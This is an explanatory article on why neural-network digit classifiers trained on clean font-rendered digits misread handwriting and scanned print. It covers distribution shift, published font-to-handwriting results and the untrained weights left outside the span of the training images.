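# Why a digit classifier trained only on clean synthetic digits misreads handwriting and real print

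## Digit images, classifiers and the difference between training and test data

A digit classifier is a program that takes a small image of one digit and outputs a label from 0 to 9. Banks have used such programs to read cheques, and postal services have used them to sort letters. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) argues that handwriting varies too much for rules written by programmers to work well. Engineers instead collect images with known labels and fit a neural network to them. A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and fitting means changing the weights until the outputs agree with the labels.

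Labelled images take a lot of work to collect, because somebody has to gather the digits and check each one. A computer can draw digits from font files with little effort, and labelling them takes no extra work, since the program picks each digit before drawing it. But a network trained on such drawings can classify more drawings of the same kind almost perfectly and still misread digits that people wrote or that a camera captured.

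### From pixels to a label

A 28×28-pixel greyscale image is a grid of 784 numbers, each giving the intensity of one pixel, usually from 0 to 255. The simplest networks flatten the grid by joining its rows end to end into a single list $x$ of 784 numbers.

The most basic classifier then computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{k=1}^{784} w_{ik}\,x_k + b_i$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight that connects pixel $k$ to digit $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. The ten results are the logits, the raw scores for the ten classes. This classifier has 7,850 adjustable numbers, and LeCun and colleagues measured its error rate on handwritten digits at 12%. Larger networks put hidden layers between the pixels and the ten logits. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function, so later layers can respond to combinations of pixels.

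The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{o_j}}$$

Suppose an image gets a logit of 5 for the digit 3, a logit of 3 for the digit 8, and 0 for every other digit. Softmax gives the 3 a probability of about 84%, the 8 about 11%, and each of the other digits a little over half a percent. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier predicts the digit with the largest logit.

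The ten probabilities always add up to 1, even for an image of a coffee stain or a letter Q, because the formula has no eleventh option for "none of these". A high probability therefore means only that one digit scored well above the other nine, not that the image resembles anything in the training data.

### Training

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the correct digit $y$. The loss for the image above is 0.17 if it really is a 3 and 2.17 if it is an 8. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on every image.

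Training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

The search method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

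$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, an algorithm, finds the slopes for all the weights by working backwards from the output. In practice the computer updates the weights after every image or small batch rather than after a full pass through the data. LeCun and colleagues made twenty passes through 60,000 images, lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.00001 as they went.

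The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which is $p_j - 1$ for the correct digit and $p_j$ for each of the others. Each training step therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the rest, in proportion to the remaining error. The loss never reaches zero with finite weights, so these adjustments continue, but shrink, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

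The images in this average are the source data, on which the network is trained. The target data are the images it must classify in use. Because no target image appears in $L(\theta)$, gradient descent does not select for weights that suit the target data among those that fit the source data equally well.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input, so a layer of 100 units on a 28 by 28 image needs 78,400 weights. Nothing in the design of such a network specifies which pixels are neighbours. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that scrambling the pixels of all the images in the same fixed way would give similar results. The layer also doesn't apply what it has learned at one position to another. A stroke that moves three pixels to the right is multiplied by different weights, and the network handles it only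 if the training images also included strokes there.

A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The first layer of LeNet-5, the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues built, has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter has 25 weights and one constant, so the layer has 156 adjustable numbers, shared across 122,304 connections. Moving the digit moves the pattern of filter responses by the same amount without otherwise changing it. The next layer averages the responses over small neighbourhoods, which makes the exact position of a stroke matter less.

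On handwritten digits, LeNet-5 had a test error of 0.95%, compared with 4.7% for a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 300 units and 3.05% for one with two hidden layers. A convolutional design makes a network somewhat tolerant of changes in position, size and shape, but tolerance of reversed contrast or a textured background has to come from the training images or from preprocessing that removes the variation.

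### Clean synthetic digits and the two kinds of target data

Clean synthetic digits are images that a computer draws from fonts or templates, with no noise, no distortion and no variation between writers. *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)* (Magre and Brown, 2022) describes one example, a collection made from Google's free fonts. A program draws each character in black on a white canvas, inverts the grey values, then crops, scales and centres the character. The digit part of the collection has 29,900 images in 2,990 font styles, with one image of each digit per style. Drawing a digit again in the same style would produce the same pixels, so the variety in such a set depends on the number of styles. Someone who renders 60,000 digits from a single font with fixed settings has only ten different images.

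One kind of target data is handwriting, in which a digit's shape varies between writers and between attempts by the same writer. Another is captured print, meaning printed digits that a scanner or camera has recorded. The shape may come from a font in the training set, but the recording adds blur, uneven light, tilt, or pieces of whatever was next to the digit.

The standard handwriting set is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It derives from forms collected by NIST, the US standards agency, and mixes digits written by Census Bureau employees with digits written by high-school students. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, describes its normalisation, the fixed processing of each image before the network receives it. The makers scaled each black-and-white original to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which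 produced grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. They then placed it in a 28 by 28 field with the centre of mass of its pixels in the middle. The files store the background as 0 and full ink as 255, which most software displays as light ink on a dark ground.

A scan of dark ink on white paper normally has these values the other way round. Without an inversion step, an image that a person reads easily reaches the network with nearly every pixel at the opposite extreme. Much smaller differences can also matter. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost MNIST processing code and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on the same digits with correct centring did substantially worse on the standard test set.

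Three other collections appear alongside MNIST in this literature:

- USPS contains 9,298 greyscale images, 16 by 16 pixels, of digits from handwritten zip codes on American mail.
- SVHN, which Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, introduced, has over 600,000 digits cropped from Street View photographs of house numbers.
- TMNIST's digit set has the 2,990 font styles described above, processed to match MNIST's format.

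### Distribution shift

We can treat the source data as samples from a probability distribution $p_S(x, y)$ over images $x$ and labels $y$, and the target data as samples from another distribution, $p_T(x, y)$. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes three kinds of shift, according to which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given image stays the same. For example, a network trained on printed 4s with closed tops may have to classify handwritten 4s with open tops. Readers call both shapes a 4, but the open one was rare or absent in training. Further sampling from the same source helps only if the open 4 lies within the source's support, the set of inputs the source can produce, because a large enough sample will then contain some.

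In label shift, the frequencies of the digits change but the images of each digit stay the same. Training sets often contain equal numbers of all ten digits, whereas price tags may contain many 9s. Label shift alone cannot explain why a classifier that does well on every digit in training fails elsewhere. If it reads 99% of the 9s and 99% of the 2s correctly, it will still do so however the digits are mixed.

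Concept shift is a change in which digit a shape represents. Many Europeans write a 1 as a vertical stem with a long upstroke at its top left, which an American reader may take for a 7. Because identical pixels can have different correct labels in the two places, no classifier that looks only at the image can be right in both.

Going from fonts to handwriting or captured print is mainly covariate shift, though the fit is not perfect. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption when the image causes the label, but a writer decides on a digit before making the mark, so here the label causes the image. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the assumption also holds when the image determines the label with certainty, as it nearly does for most legible digits. The exceptions are ambiguous scrawls and shapes like the European 1, which involve some concept shift.

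### What a held-out test set measures

To judge a network, engineers set some images aside, train it on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out images. They seldom judge it by its accuracy on the training images, since it could have memorised them. LeCun and colleagues treat held-out accuracy as an estimate of what matters, the error rate in the field.

The error rate on a test set is a good estimate of the error rate on more data from the same source. With 10,000 test images, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier lies within about one percentage point of the true one, with 95% confidence. Yadav and Bottou checked this on MNIST, whose makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. A version of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST misread 0.82% of the released digits and 1.08% of reconstructions of the other 50,000, a difference too small to have badly misled anyone.

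Let $R_S$ be the error rate on the source distribution $p_S$ and $R_T$ the error rate on the target distribution. A random split of the source data gives a test set from $p_S$, so the error rate on it estimates $R_S$. Enlarging the test set makes this estimate more precise but adds no information about $R_T$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare such a test to a contract that covers only future data from the training distribution. If every rendered digit in the collection has a blank background, then so does every held-out image, and the test cannot detect that a network would fail on any other background.

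Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately simple experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. It had been classifying by position, which the first test could not reveal because every star and moon was in its usual position.

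*Dive into Deep Learning* tells a similar story about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The mechanism is the same as with the stars and moons, but the book gives no figures and does not name the company, so the story is more an illustration than evidence.

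Models that score better on source data often score better on other data too, and some researchers have recommended choosing models on that basis. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) disputes this advice, concluding that without further assumptions, source accuracy does not reliably predict which model will do best on different data. The direct way to find out how well a font-trained network reads handwriting is to test it on labelled handwriting.

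Accuracy on such a test should be compared with a baseline of 10%. With ten equally common digits, random guessing gets one image in ten right, and so does a network that always answers 3. A score of 50% on handwriting would mean that a good part of what the network learned from fonts carries over, even though it misreads half the images. If some digits are more common than others, always answering with the most common one scores above 10%, and that score becomes the baseline.

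## What happens when classifiers trained on fonts are tested on handwriting

Few researchers have trained a classifier only on rendered digits and published its error rate on handwriting. Most people who train on fonts want a working reader for a script with little handwriting data or are testing a new training method, so they distort the fonts first and say little about how undistorted fonts perform. Published accuracy for classifiers trained without handwriting ranges from worse than giving the same answer every time to about 90%. Much of that difference seems to come from how varied the training images were.

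### Adding variety in steps

The most informative series of results is in *Handwritten Digit Recognition under Constrained Training Conditions* (2017), by Helali, Alneghaimish and Ahmad. They trained on printed Arabic-Indic digits and tested on 3,035 handwritten ones from real bank cheques. Arabic-Indic digits are used with Arabic script in much of the Middle East. Their zero is a dot and their one is a vertical stroke.

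Their classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measurements of the ink, then votes on the digit's label. To get these measurements, the researchers scaled each image to a width of 64 pixels and moved an 8-pixel-wide window across it in steps of 4 pixels. In each window they took nine geometric measurements, such as the height of the ink's upper edge, the slope of that edge and the share of the window that ink covers. The results therefore show how far printed shapes differ from handwritten ones when described by one hand-designed set of measurements. They are only indirect evidence about a neural network that learns its own features from pixels.

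Helali and colleagues trained on eight fonts one at a time, using just ten images for each. The error rates ranged from 31.9% for a plain font called Ahram to 75.1% for one called Text. Zeros are so common on cheques that they made up 1,574 of the 3,035 test digits (52%). A program that always answered zero would therefore have an error rate of 48%, rather than the 90% expected if all digits were equally common, and only two of the eight fonts did better than 48%. The zeros also make the fonts hard to compare, since a font whose dot happened to match the handwritten dots would get up to about half the test set right from that digit alone.

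When the researchers trained a classifier on ten handwritten digits, one of each, its error rate was comparable to that of classifiers trained on some of the fonts. The printed shapes therefore explain only part of the failure, since ten images are very few from any source. More handwriting adds new shapes, and with 64 handwritten samples of each digit, 640 in all, the error rate fell to 2.7%.

Pooling the eight fonts gave 80 training images and an error rate of 23.8%, well below that of the best single font. The researchers then used augmentation, training on altered copies of the images with the same labels. They rotated each printed digit by up to 10 degrees either way and separately stretched or shrank its height and width by up to half. This produced 2,480 images, and the error rate fell to 12.6%. The classifier, the measurements and the test digits were the same throughout, so the improvement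 must have come from the training images. The researchers based the alterations only on their assumption that handwriting varies in tilt and proportions, without using any information about the people who wrote the cheques.

An error rate of 12.6% is still more than four times the rate after training on 640 handwritten digits, and the zeros may make it look better than it is. The forest misread 382 digits. If it read every zero correctly, all of those errors fell among the other 1,461 digits, and its error rate on them was 26%. The actual rate on nonzero digits is unknown, because Helali and colleagues break down the results by digit only for the forest trained on handwriting.

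Their last step was self-training, in which a model retrains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled data. The forest labelled the test digits, and the researchers added the 85% with the most confident labels to the training set and retrained the forest. The error rate was 7.8% after one round and 2.96% after four, then rose to 3.3% by the sixth. Most of the confident labels must have been right, so each round gave the forest real handwritten shapes that the fonts lacked. By comparison, a forest trained on 6,275 correctly labelled handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.45%.

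The 2.96% and the 1.45% measure different things. By the fourth round, the forest had trained on most of the test images, using its own labels rather than the true ones. A bank with unlabelled cheques could do the same. But the researchers chose the 85% threshold by comparing error rates on the test digits, and 2.96% is the lowest error rate of six rounds. Both choices require true labels, which the bank would not have. The error rate on new cheques would probably be higher, though we can't estimate by how much from this experiment.

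### Shapes that no distortion of the font produces

A neural network trained on far more images did worse than the augmented forest. In *Fonts-2-Handwriting*, Prabhu, Han and colleagues (2019) began with one image of each digit in five Indian scripts: Kannada, Tamil, Gujarati, Malayalam and Devanagari. All the images came from a single font family, Lohit.

Prabhu and colleagues then used elastic distortion to make variants of each image. A program gives every pixel a random displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and then shifts the pixels. This makes the strokes slightly wobbly, as if drawn by an unsteady hand. They chose the range of smoothing by eye so that the digits looked realistic.

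They enlarged the set with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from a reference collection, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell apart from that collection. Here the reference collection consisted of distorted fonts, so the GAN could add no information about real handwriting. The final training set had 140,000 images, with four elastic distortions for every three GAN images.

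The researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network with 1.2 million weights on this set. It correctly classified 60% to 75% of the handwritten digits, depending on the script. The test digits, 1,280 per script, came from scans of a grid that someone filled in by hand on squared paper.

A difference in image format between these scans and MNIST can't explain the errors. Prabhu and colleagues tested an MNIST-trained network on the Kannada scans. It recognised all the zeros, which have the same shape in both systems. The Kannada 3 and 7 resemble a Western 2, and the network classified 100% of the 3s and 97.7% of the 7s as 2s. The scans were therefore close to MNIST in contrast, size and position. But this check did not cover the rendered digits, and a difference in line thickness or placement between them and the scans may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

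Part of the failure occurred because Lohit's 6 in Kannada and Gujarati has a different shape from the 6 on the handwritten sheets. The network recognised only 0.7% of the handwritten Gujarati sixes, which would have lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points if all ten digits were equally common. The training data contained no sixes of the handwritten form. Elastic distortion bends a character's strokes but doesn't replace one form of the character with another, so adding more distorted copies of Lohit's 6 would not have helped.

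When the researchers moved 280 of the handwritten images into the training set and tested on the other 1,000, accuracy on the Gujarati 6 rose to 95%, and overall accuracy rose substantially in every script. The added images came from the same sheets as the test images, and perhaps from the same hand, so part of this gain may be specific to one person's writing.

*How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?* (2026) found that synthetic training pages gave better results on handwriting when they used real handwritten characters instead of fonts that imitate handwriting. In one set of pages, 24% used a handwriting typeface, half of them with extra distortion of the strokes. For another set, the researchers redrew the Thai characters on the same pages from a bank of 5,953 real glyphs and kept the labels, layout, ink height and ink colour unchanged. A handwriting typeface usually stores only one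 drawing of each character. The experiment used running text rather than isolated digits, but the digits in a font file have the same limitation.

### Many fonts in MNIST's format

In *Exploiting synthetic images for real-world image recognition*, Maton, van Gemert and colleagues drew the ten Western digits in 149 open-source fonts at 47 angles, from 47 degrees one way to 46 degrees the other, and normalised the images in the same way as MNIST. They held back 10,030 of the 70,030 images at random for testing, so the test images showed mostly the same fonts as the training images, at nearby angles.

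The researchers mainly studied a GAN that alters font images to look like MNIST. It is trained to change few pixels, keep the digit's label recognisable and produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. They tried thirteen mixtures, from 60 real digits with 59,940 font images to 54,000 real digits with 6,000 font images. For each mixture, they trained classifiers on the real digits, the font images, the GAN's output and combinations of these, usually five times each. They conclude that adding GAN images to real digits improves accuracy on MNIST when the GAN is trained on more than 385 real digits.

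The raw results in their appendix point to a different conclusion, because the names of the test sets appear to be in the wrong places. Here are the average accuracies for the mixture of 6,000 real and 54,000 rendered digits, with each printed name followed by what the column probably contains:

| Training images | "font" (probably MNIST) | "gan" (probably fonts) | "mnist+gan" (probably GAN images) | "mnist" (probably MNIST and GAN images) |
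|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 87.0% | 99.6% | 59.5% | 76.7% |
| MNIST | 98.1% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| GAN images | 63.6% | 44.5% | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| MNIST and fonts | 90.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 90.0% |
| MNIST and GAN images | 96.5% | 68.0% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

As the table is labeled, a network trained on 54,000 font images correctly classifies 87% of font images, while one trained only on handwriting correctly classifies 98% of them. The same odd pattern appears across the mixtures, with font-trained networks scoring between 82% and 87% in the "font" column and MNIST-trained networks reaching 99.4%. If the labels are misplaced, as the results suggest, networks trained on a single kind of image do best on that kind, as expected.

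The corrected names also remove another contradiction. In the mixture with 3,360 real digits, the MNIST-trained networks score 9.5% in the "mnist+gan" column, about the same as random guessing. They could hardly score that low on a test set containing many MNIST digits, but they could on GAN images alone, because many of those images had wrong labels. Maton and colleagues noticed that a GAN trained on few real digits sometimes turned a 1 and a 2 into the same 8-like shape while each kept its old label.

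On this reading, the networks trained on rotated fonts scored up to 99.6% on fonts and between 82% and 87% on MNIST. The number of font images made little difference to MNIST accuracy, which was 84% with 6,000 images and 87% with 54,000. According to the paper's text, accuracy falls as the number of font images grows, but a marked fall appears only in the two columns that probably include GAN images. Networks trained on 54,000 MNIST digits did no better in the other direction, correctly reading 81% of the font images, many of which were tilted further than people normally write.

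The claimed benefit of the GAN disappears too. The evidence for it is the "mnist" column, where adding GAN images to 6,000 real digits raises accuracy from 89.9% to 96.8%. If that test set contains GAN images, a network trained on such images has an advantage. In the column that is probably MNIST, the same addition lowers accuracy from 98.1% to 96.5%, and adding GAN images lowers accuracy in all thirteen mixtures.

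This study should carry limited weight because its interpretation depends on a strong inference about column names. The runs also varied a good deal. With 6,000 font images, the standard deviation over five runs was 8 percentage points. Four runs near 88% and one near 69% would produce roughly that spread, so the averages may understate what a typical font-trained network achieved.

Jin and Rinard (2020) got a similar result with a far smaller training set in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*. Using one font image per digit, they reached 81.9% accuracy on MNIST with ordinary augmentation and 90.2% with their full method.

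### Undistorted fonts and recent tests

The neural networks above were all trained on rotated or otherwise altered fonts. In *Matching component analysis for transfer learning*, Clum, Mixon and Scarnati (2019) used undistorted fonts, but with a simpler classifier and only as a comparison for their own method. They resized font digits and MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and applied a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the ten training images closest to a new image and takes their most common label. Trained on fonts, the classifier distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s with 100% accuracy, 2s from 5s with 98%, and 4s from 9s with 89%.

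These scores are high partly because the classifier had only two digits to choose between. Guessing would score 50%, and a handwritten 4 could not be misread as a 6 when the only choices were 4 and 9. A classifier for all ten digits has to separate 45 such pairs and pick the correct digit over nine others. To save computing time, the researchers also narrowed a collection of 56,443 fonts to 5,000 whose digits tended to lie close to MNIST's. This probably raised the scores, and it can't be done without handwritten digits to compare against. The experiment still suggests that a very large font collection contains many shapes close to handwritten ones. The scores were lowest for 4 and 9, where a small difference at the top of the digit can change the label.

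TMNIST, the set of font digits in MNIST's format, would suit a test with all ten digits, but Magre and Brown report no results on handwriting. Reichart, Baykara and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization*. They assembled 18 collections of digits, including TMNIST, MNIST and digits from Swedish church records, then trained a separate small convolutional network on each collection and tested it on all the others. They present the accuracies as a matrix and do not discuss the font-to-MNIST result in the text.

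Another experiment by Reichart and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They trained a model on many collections together, with the handwritten zip codes of USPS as the target. Their method gives a collection more weight when its digits produce internal features similar to those of the target digits. Early in training, the largest weights went to MNIST and TMNIST, which contains font digits in MNIST's format. Later the weights shifted towards a version of USPS with coloured backgrounds and a set of synthetic digits. So at first, the font digits produced features closer to those of handwritten zip codes than most other collections did. Similar features do not guarantee correct labels, so the weights do not measure how accurately a classifier trained on fonts would read handwriting.

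The research literature appears to contain no other font-to-handwriting digit test from 2025 or 2026. It also seems to lack a figure for the simplest case, a neural network trained on undistorted fonts and tested on all ten MNIST digits.

### Training variation and accuracy

The table below shows all the results converted to accuracies. The first three rows, from Helali and colleagues, give the fairest comparison because only the training images change between them. Results from different research groups also differ in script, handwriting and classifier. For example, Prabhu and colleagues started from one font image per digit, as did Jin and Rinard, but the gap between their results may come as much from the scripts as from the augmentation.

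The number of images is a poor guide to accuracy. Ten font images with ordinary augmentation led to almost the same score on MNIST as tens of thousands of images from 149 fonts, and 140,000 distorted images did not make up for a 6 of the wrong shape. The kind of variation among the images appears to matter more than their number, although other differences between the experiments could also explain these results.

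| Study | Training images | Handwriting in the test | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing or a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helali and colleagues | One font, 10 images | Arabic-Indic cheque digits | 25–68% | 52% |
| Helali and colleagues | Eight fonts, 80 images | Same | 76.2% | 52% |
| Helali and colleagues | Eight fonts with rotation and scaling, 2,480 images | Same | 87.4% | 52% |
| Helali and colleagues | The same 2,480 images, plus self-training on the test images | Same | 97.0% | 52% |
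| Helali and colleagues | 6,275 handwritten digits | Same | 98.6% | 52% |
| Prabhu and colleagues | One font with elastic distortion and GAN images, 140,000 images | Five Indian scripts | 60–75% | About 10% |
| Jin and Rinard | One font image per digit with ordinary augmentation | MNIST | 81.9% | About 10% |
| Maton and colleagues | 149 fonts at 47 angles, 6,000 to 59,940 images | MNIST, on the corrected reading | 82–87% | About 10% |
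| Clum and colleagues | Undistorted fonts, two digits at a time | MNIST | 89–100% | About 50% |

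## What clean training images leave undetermined in the network

The variety of the training images matters because gradient descent can change a network's first-layer weights only along patterns that those images contain. Along every other pattern, the weights keep their random initial values. These values don't affect the network's output on the rendered digits, so it can classify those digits perfectly whatever the values are. But they do affect its output when a handwritten or photographed digit has ink where no training digit did.

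### Weights that training never changes

The reason is easiest to follow for a single hidden unit in a fully connected network. Let pixel values run from 0 for background to 1 for full ink. Hidden unit $j$ computes

$$h_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

where the dot stands for the weighted sum of the pixels. Most current networks then apply the ReLU function, which keeps $h_j$ if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise.

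By the chain rule, the slope of the loss $\ell$ on one image with respect to the unit's 784 weights is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \delta_j\,x, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}$$

Backpropagation calculates $\delta_j$, a single number that multiplies the whole image. The gradient for one image is therefore a scaled copy of that image, and the gradient for the training set is a weighted sum of the training images. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of such a sum, so after any number of steps

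$$w_j^{\text{final}} = w_j^{\text{initial}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ij}\,x_i$$

The numbers $c_{ij}$ combine the learning rate with all the errors made during training. The formula also holds for training in small batches and for momentum, a common variant that averages recent gradients.

If a pattern $u$ is orthogonal to every training image, then $u \cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. Taking the dot product of the formula with $u$ removes the sum and leaves $u \cdot w_j^{\text{final}} = u \cdot w_j^{\text{initial}}$, so training doesn't change the unit's response to $u$. Ten images span at most 10 of the 784 dimensions, and the weights keep their initial values in the remaining 774 or more. The same limit applies to 60,000 digits rendered from a single font with fixed settings, because they are copies of the same ten images.

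We can split any new image into a part $s$ that is a combination of training images and a remainder $r$ that is orthogonal to them:

$$w_j^{\text{final}} \cdot x = w_j^{\text{final}} \cdot s + w_j^{\text{initial}} \cdot r$$

Training has affected only the first term. With ten training images, what the first-layer weights have learned affects the network's response to a new image $x$ only through ten numbers, the overlaps $x_i \cdot x$ with the training images $x_i$.

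*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) gives the simplest case, linear regression with some inputs that are always zero. Any weights on those inputs fit the data equally well, and gradient descent doesn't change them from their initial values. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) calls such directions in weight space a frozen subspace and notes that the initial weights can affect errors on new data no matter how long training lasts.

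Many engineers use the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and this rescaling can move the weights in directions outside the span of the training images. But Adam can't change the weight on a pixel that is blank in every image, because the gradient for that weight is $\delta_j \times 0$ at every step.

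Programs often subtract the average pixel value from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation, which are 0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST in the experiments of *Sign Lock-In* (2026). A blank pixel then has the value −0.42 instead of 0, so training does update its weight. But the weights of all the always-blank pixels get identical updates, so together these updates act like one more constant, and the differences between the weights stay at their random starting values.

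### Stray ink on pixels that were always blank

We can estimate how much these leftover weights might matter from how they were initialized. Initial weights are commonly drawn at random with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, as in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018). For 784 pixels, the variance is 2/784 and the standard deviation about 0.05. Suppose a test image has 100 fully inked pixels that were blank in every training image. They add 100 independent random weights to $h_j$, shifting it by an amount with variance 200/784, or a standard deviation of about 0.5.

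The effect of a 0.5 shift depends on the size of the signal from the digit itself. MNIST's mean and standard deviation imply that the squared pixel values of a typical digit add up to about 88, so before training such a digit shifts the unit by about 0.47, slightly less than the stray ink does. Training usually strengthens the response to the digit and leaves the response to the stray ink unchanged. If a digit contributes 3 to a unit after training, a shift of 0.5 is a sixth of the signal. The shifts are also independent from one hidden unit to the next, so they partly cancel when the next layer adds them up. A hundred stray pixels would seldom change the label of a clear digit, but they could change the label of one whose logits for 4 and 9 are nearly equal.

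Larger changes to the background have larger effects. MNIST's format leaves a mostly blank border of 384 pixels around the 20 by 20 box. If someone forgets to invert a scan, the whole border has the value 1, and the standard deviation of the shift is about 1. Smaller initial weights reduce the effect. *Sign Lock-In* starts its MNIST networks with a standard deviation of 0.02, so 100 stray pixels would shift a unit by only 0.2. Most weights in those networks also kept their initial sign through 2,000 training steps, so even weights that training changes can retain something of their starting values.

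Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned the leftover weights into a theorem about sensitivity. They studied networks with one hidden layer, two classes and a fixed output layer, trained on data that span only part of the input space. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $\ell$ the number of dimensions without data, $m$ the number of hidden units and $k$ the number that are active for a given input. With high probability, the slope of the output in the directions without data is at least

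$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

For ten training images and half the units active, the slope in the steepest direction is about 0.5. Changing an image by a distance of 10 in that direction would change the output by about 5, if the slope stayed constant. A hundred fully inked stray pixels also amount to a distance of 10, but nobody has chosen their direction, so the change is spread over 774 dimensions and the output would move by only about 0.2. The theorem is therefore a much better explanation of why an attacker can fool such a network than of why dirt on the paper would.

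A second theorem shows that a small perturbation in a single direction can reverse the label of any data point. Its proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which Melamed and colleagues describe as a limitation of their proof technique. With 784 pixels and ten training images, only networks with three or fewer hidden units can meet this requirement. They also tested a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When they initialized the first layer with smaller weights, changing the label took larger perturbations outside those 32 dimensions. Perturbations within them were about as effective as before, which fits the idea that the sensitivity outside those dimensions comes from the initial weights.

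### A stroke in a new position

Stray ink adds a random signal. When a stroke moves, a fully connected network can also lose the signal it has learned, which is probably more serious.

Suppose the printed 1 in the training set is a vertical bar 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, and a hidden unit has learned a weight of 0.1 on each of its 40 pixels. The bar contributes 40 × 0.1 = 4 to the unit. If the bar moves one pixel to the side, only half of it overlaps the learned weights, and they contribute 2. If it moves two pixels, none of it overlaps them, and they contribute nothing. If the pixels it now covers were always blank in training, their initial weights add a random amount of about 0.3, which is small compared with the lost 4.

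Measured pixel by pixel, the moved bar is also further from the template than a blank image is. The moved bar differs from the template in 80 pixels, a distance of √80 or about 8.9, while a blank image differs in 40, a distance of √40 or about 6.3.

MNIST's centring step would put this bar back in place because the whole digit has moved, but it can't correct a slant or a single stroke that has moved relative to the others. If a 20-pixel bar leans by 11 degrees, its two ends each move about two pixels in opposite directions, and only the middle still overlaps the template.

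A shifted digit may also land where another digit's strokes were in training. If the stem of the printed 4 is just right of centre, a 1 shifted there overlaps the training image of a 4 and gets part of the response the network learned for 4s. Such errors are systematic, so networks with different initial weights will tend to make the same ones.

### Directions that training learns slowly

A large font collection removes most of the exact blind spots. TMNIST's 29,900 digits could span every dimension except those of pixels that are blank in every image. But gradient descent learns more slowly along directions in which the images vary less.

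Linear regression again gives an exact result. Let the loss be half the average squared error, and suppose that some weights $w^*$ fit every target perfectly. The gradient is then $C(w - w^*)$, where $C$ is the average of $x_i x_i^{\top}$ over the training images. Let $v$ be the average squared size of the images along one of the principal directions of $C$, which equals the variance if the data are centred on zero. One step of size $\eta$ changes the error $e$ in the weights along that direction as follows:

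$$e \leftarrow (1 - \eta v)\,e$$

With a step size of 0.1, the error halves about every 7 steps if the variance is 1 and about every 7,000 steps if it is 0.001. If the variance is zero, each step multiplies the error by exactly 1, so the error never changes. Advani and Saxe derive the continuous version of this rule, in which the error decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the variance.

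Images of digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 account for 95%. The other 631 directions share the last 5%, so each has on average about 1/130 as much variance as one of the first 86 and, by the rule above, would take about 130 times as long to learn. These figures are for handwriting. The variance of rendered digits may well be even more concentrated, because their strokes are regular.

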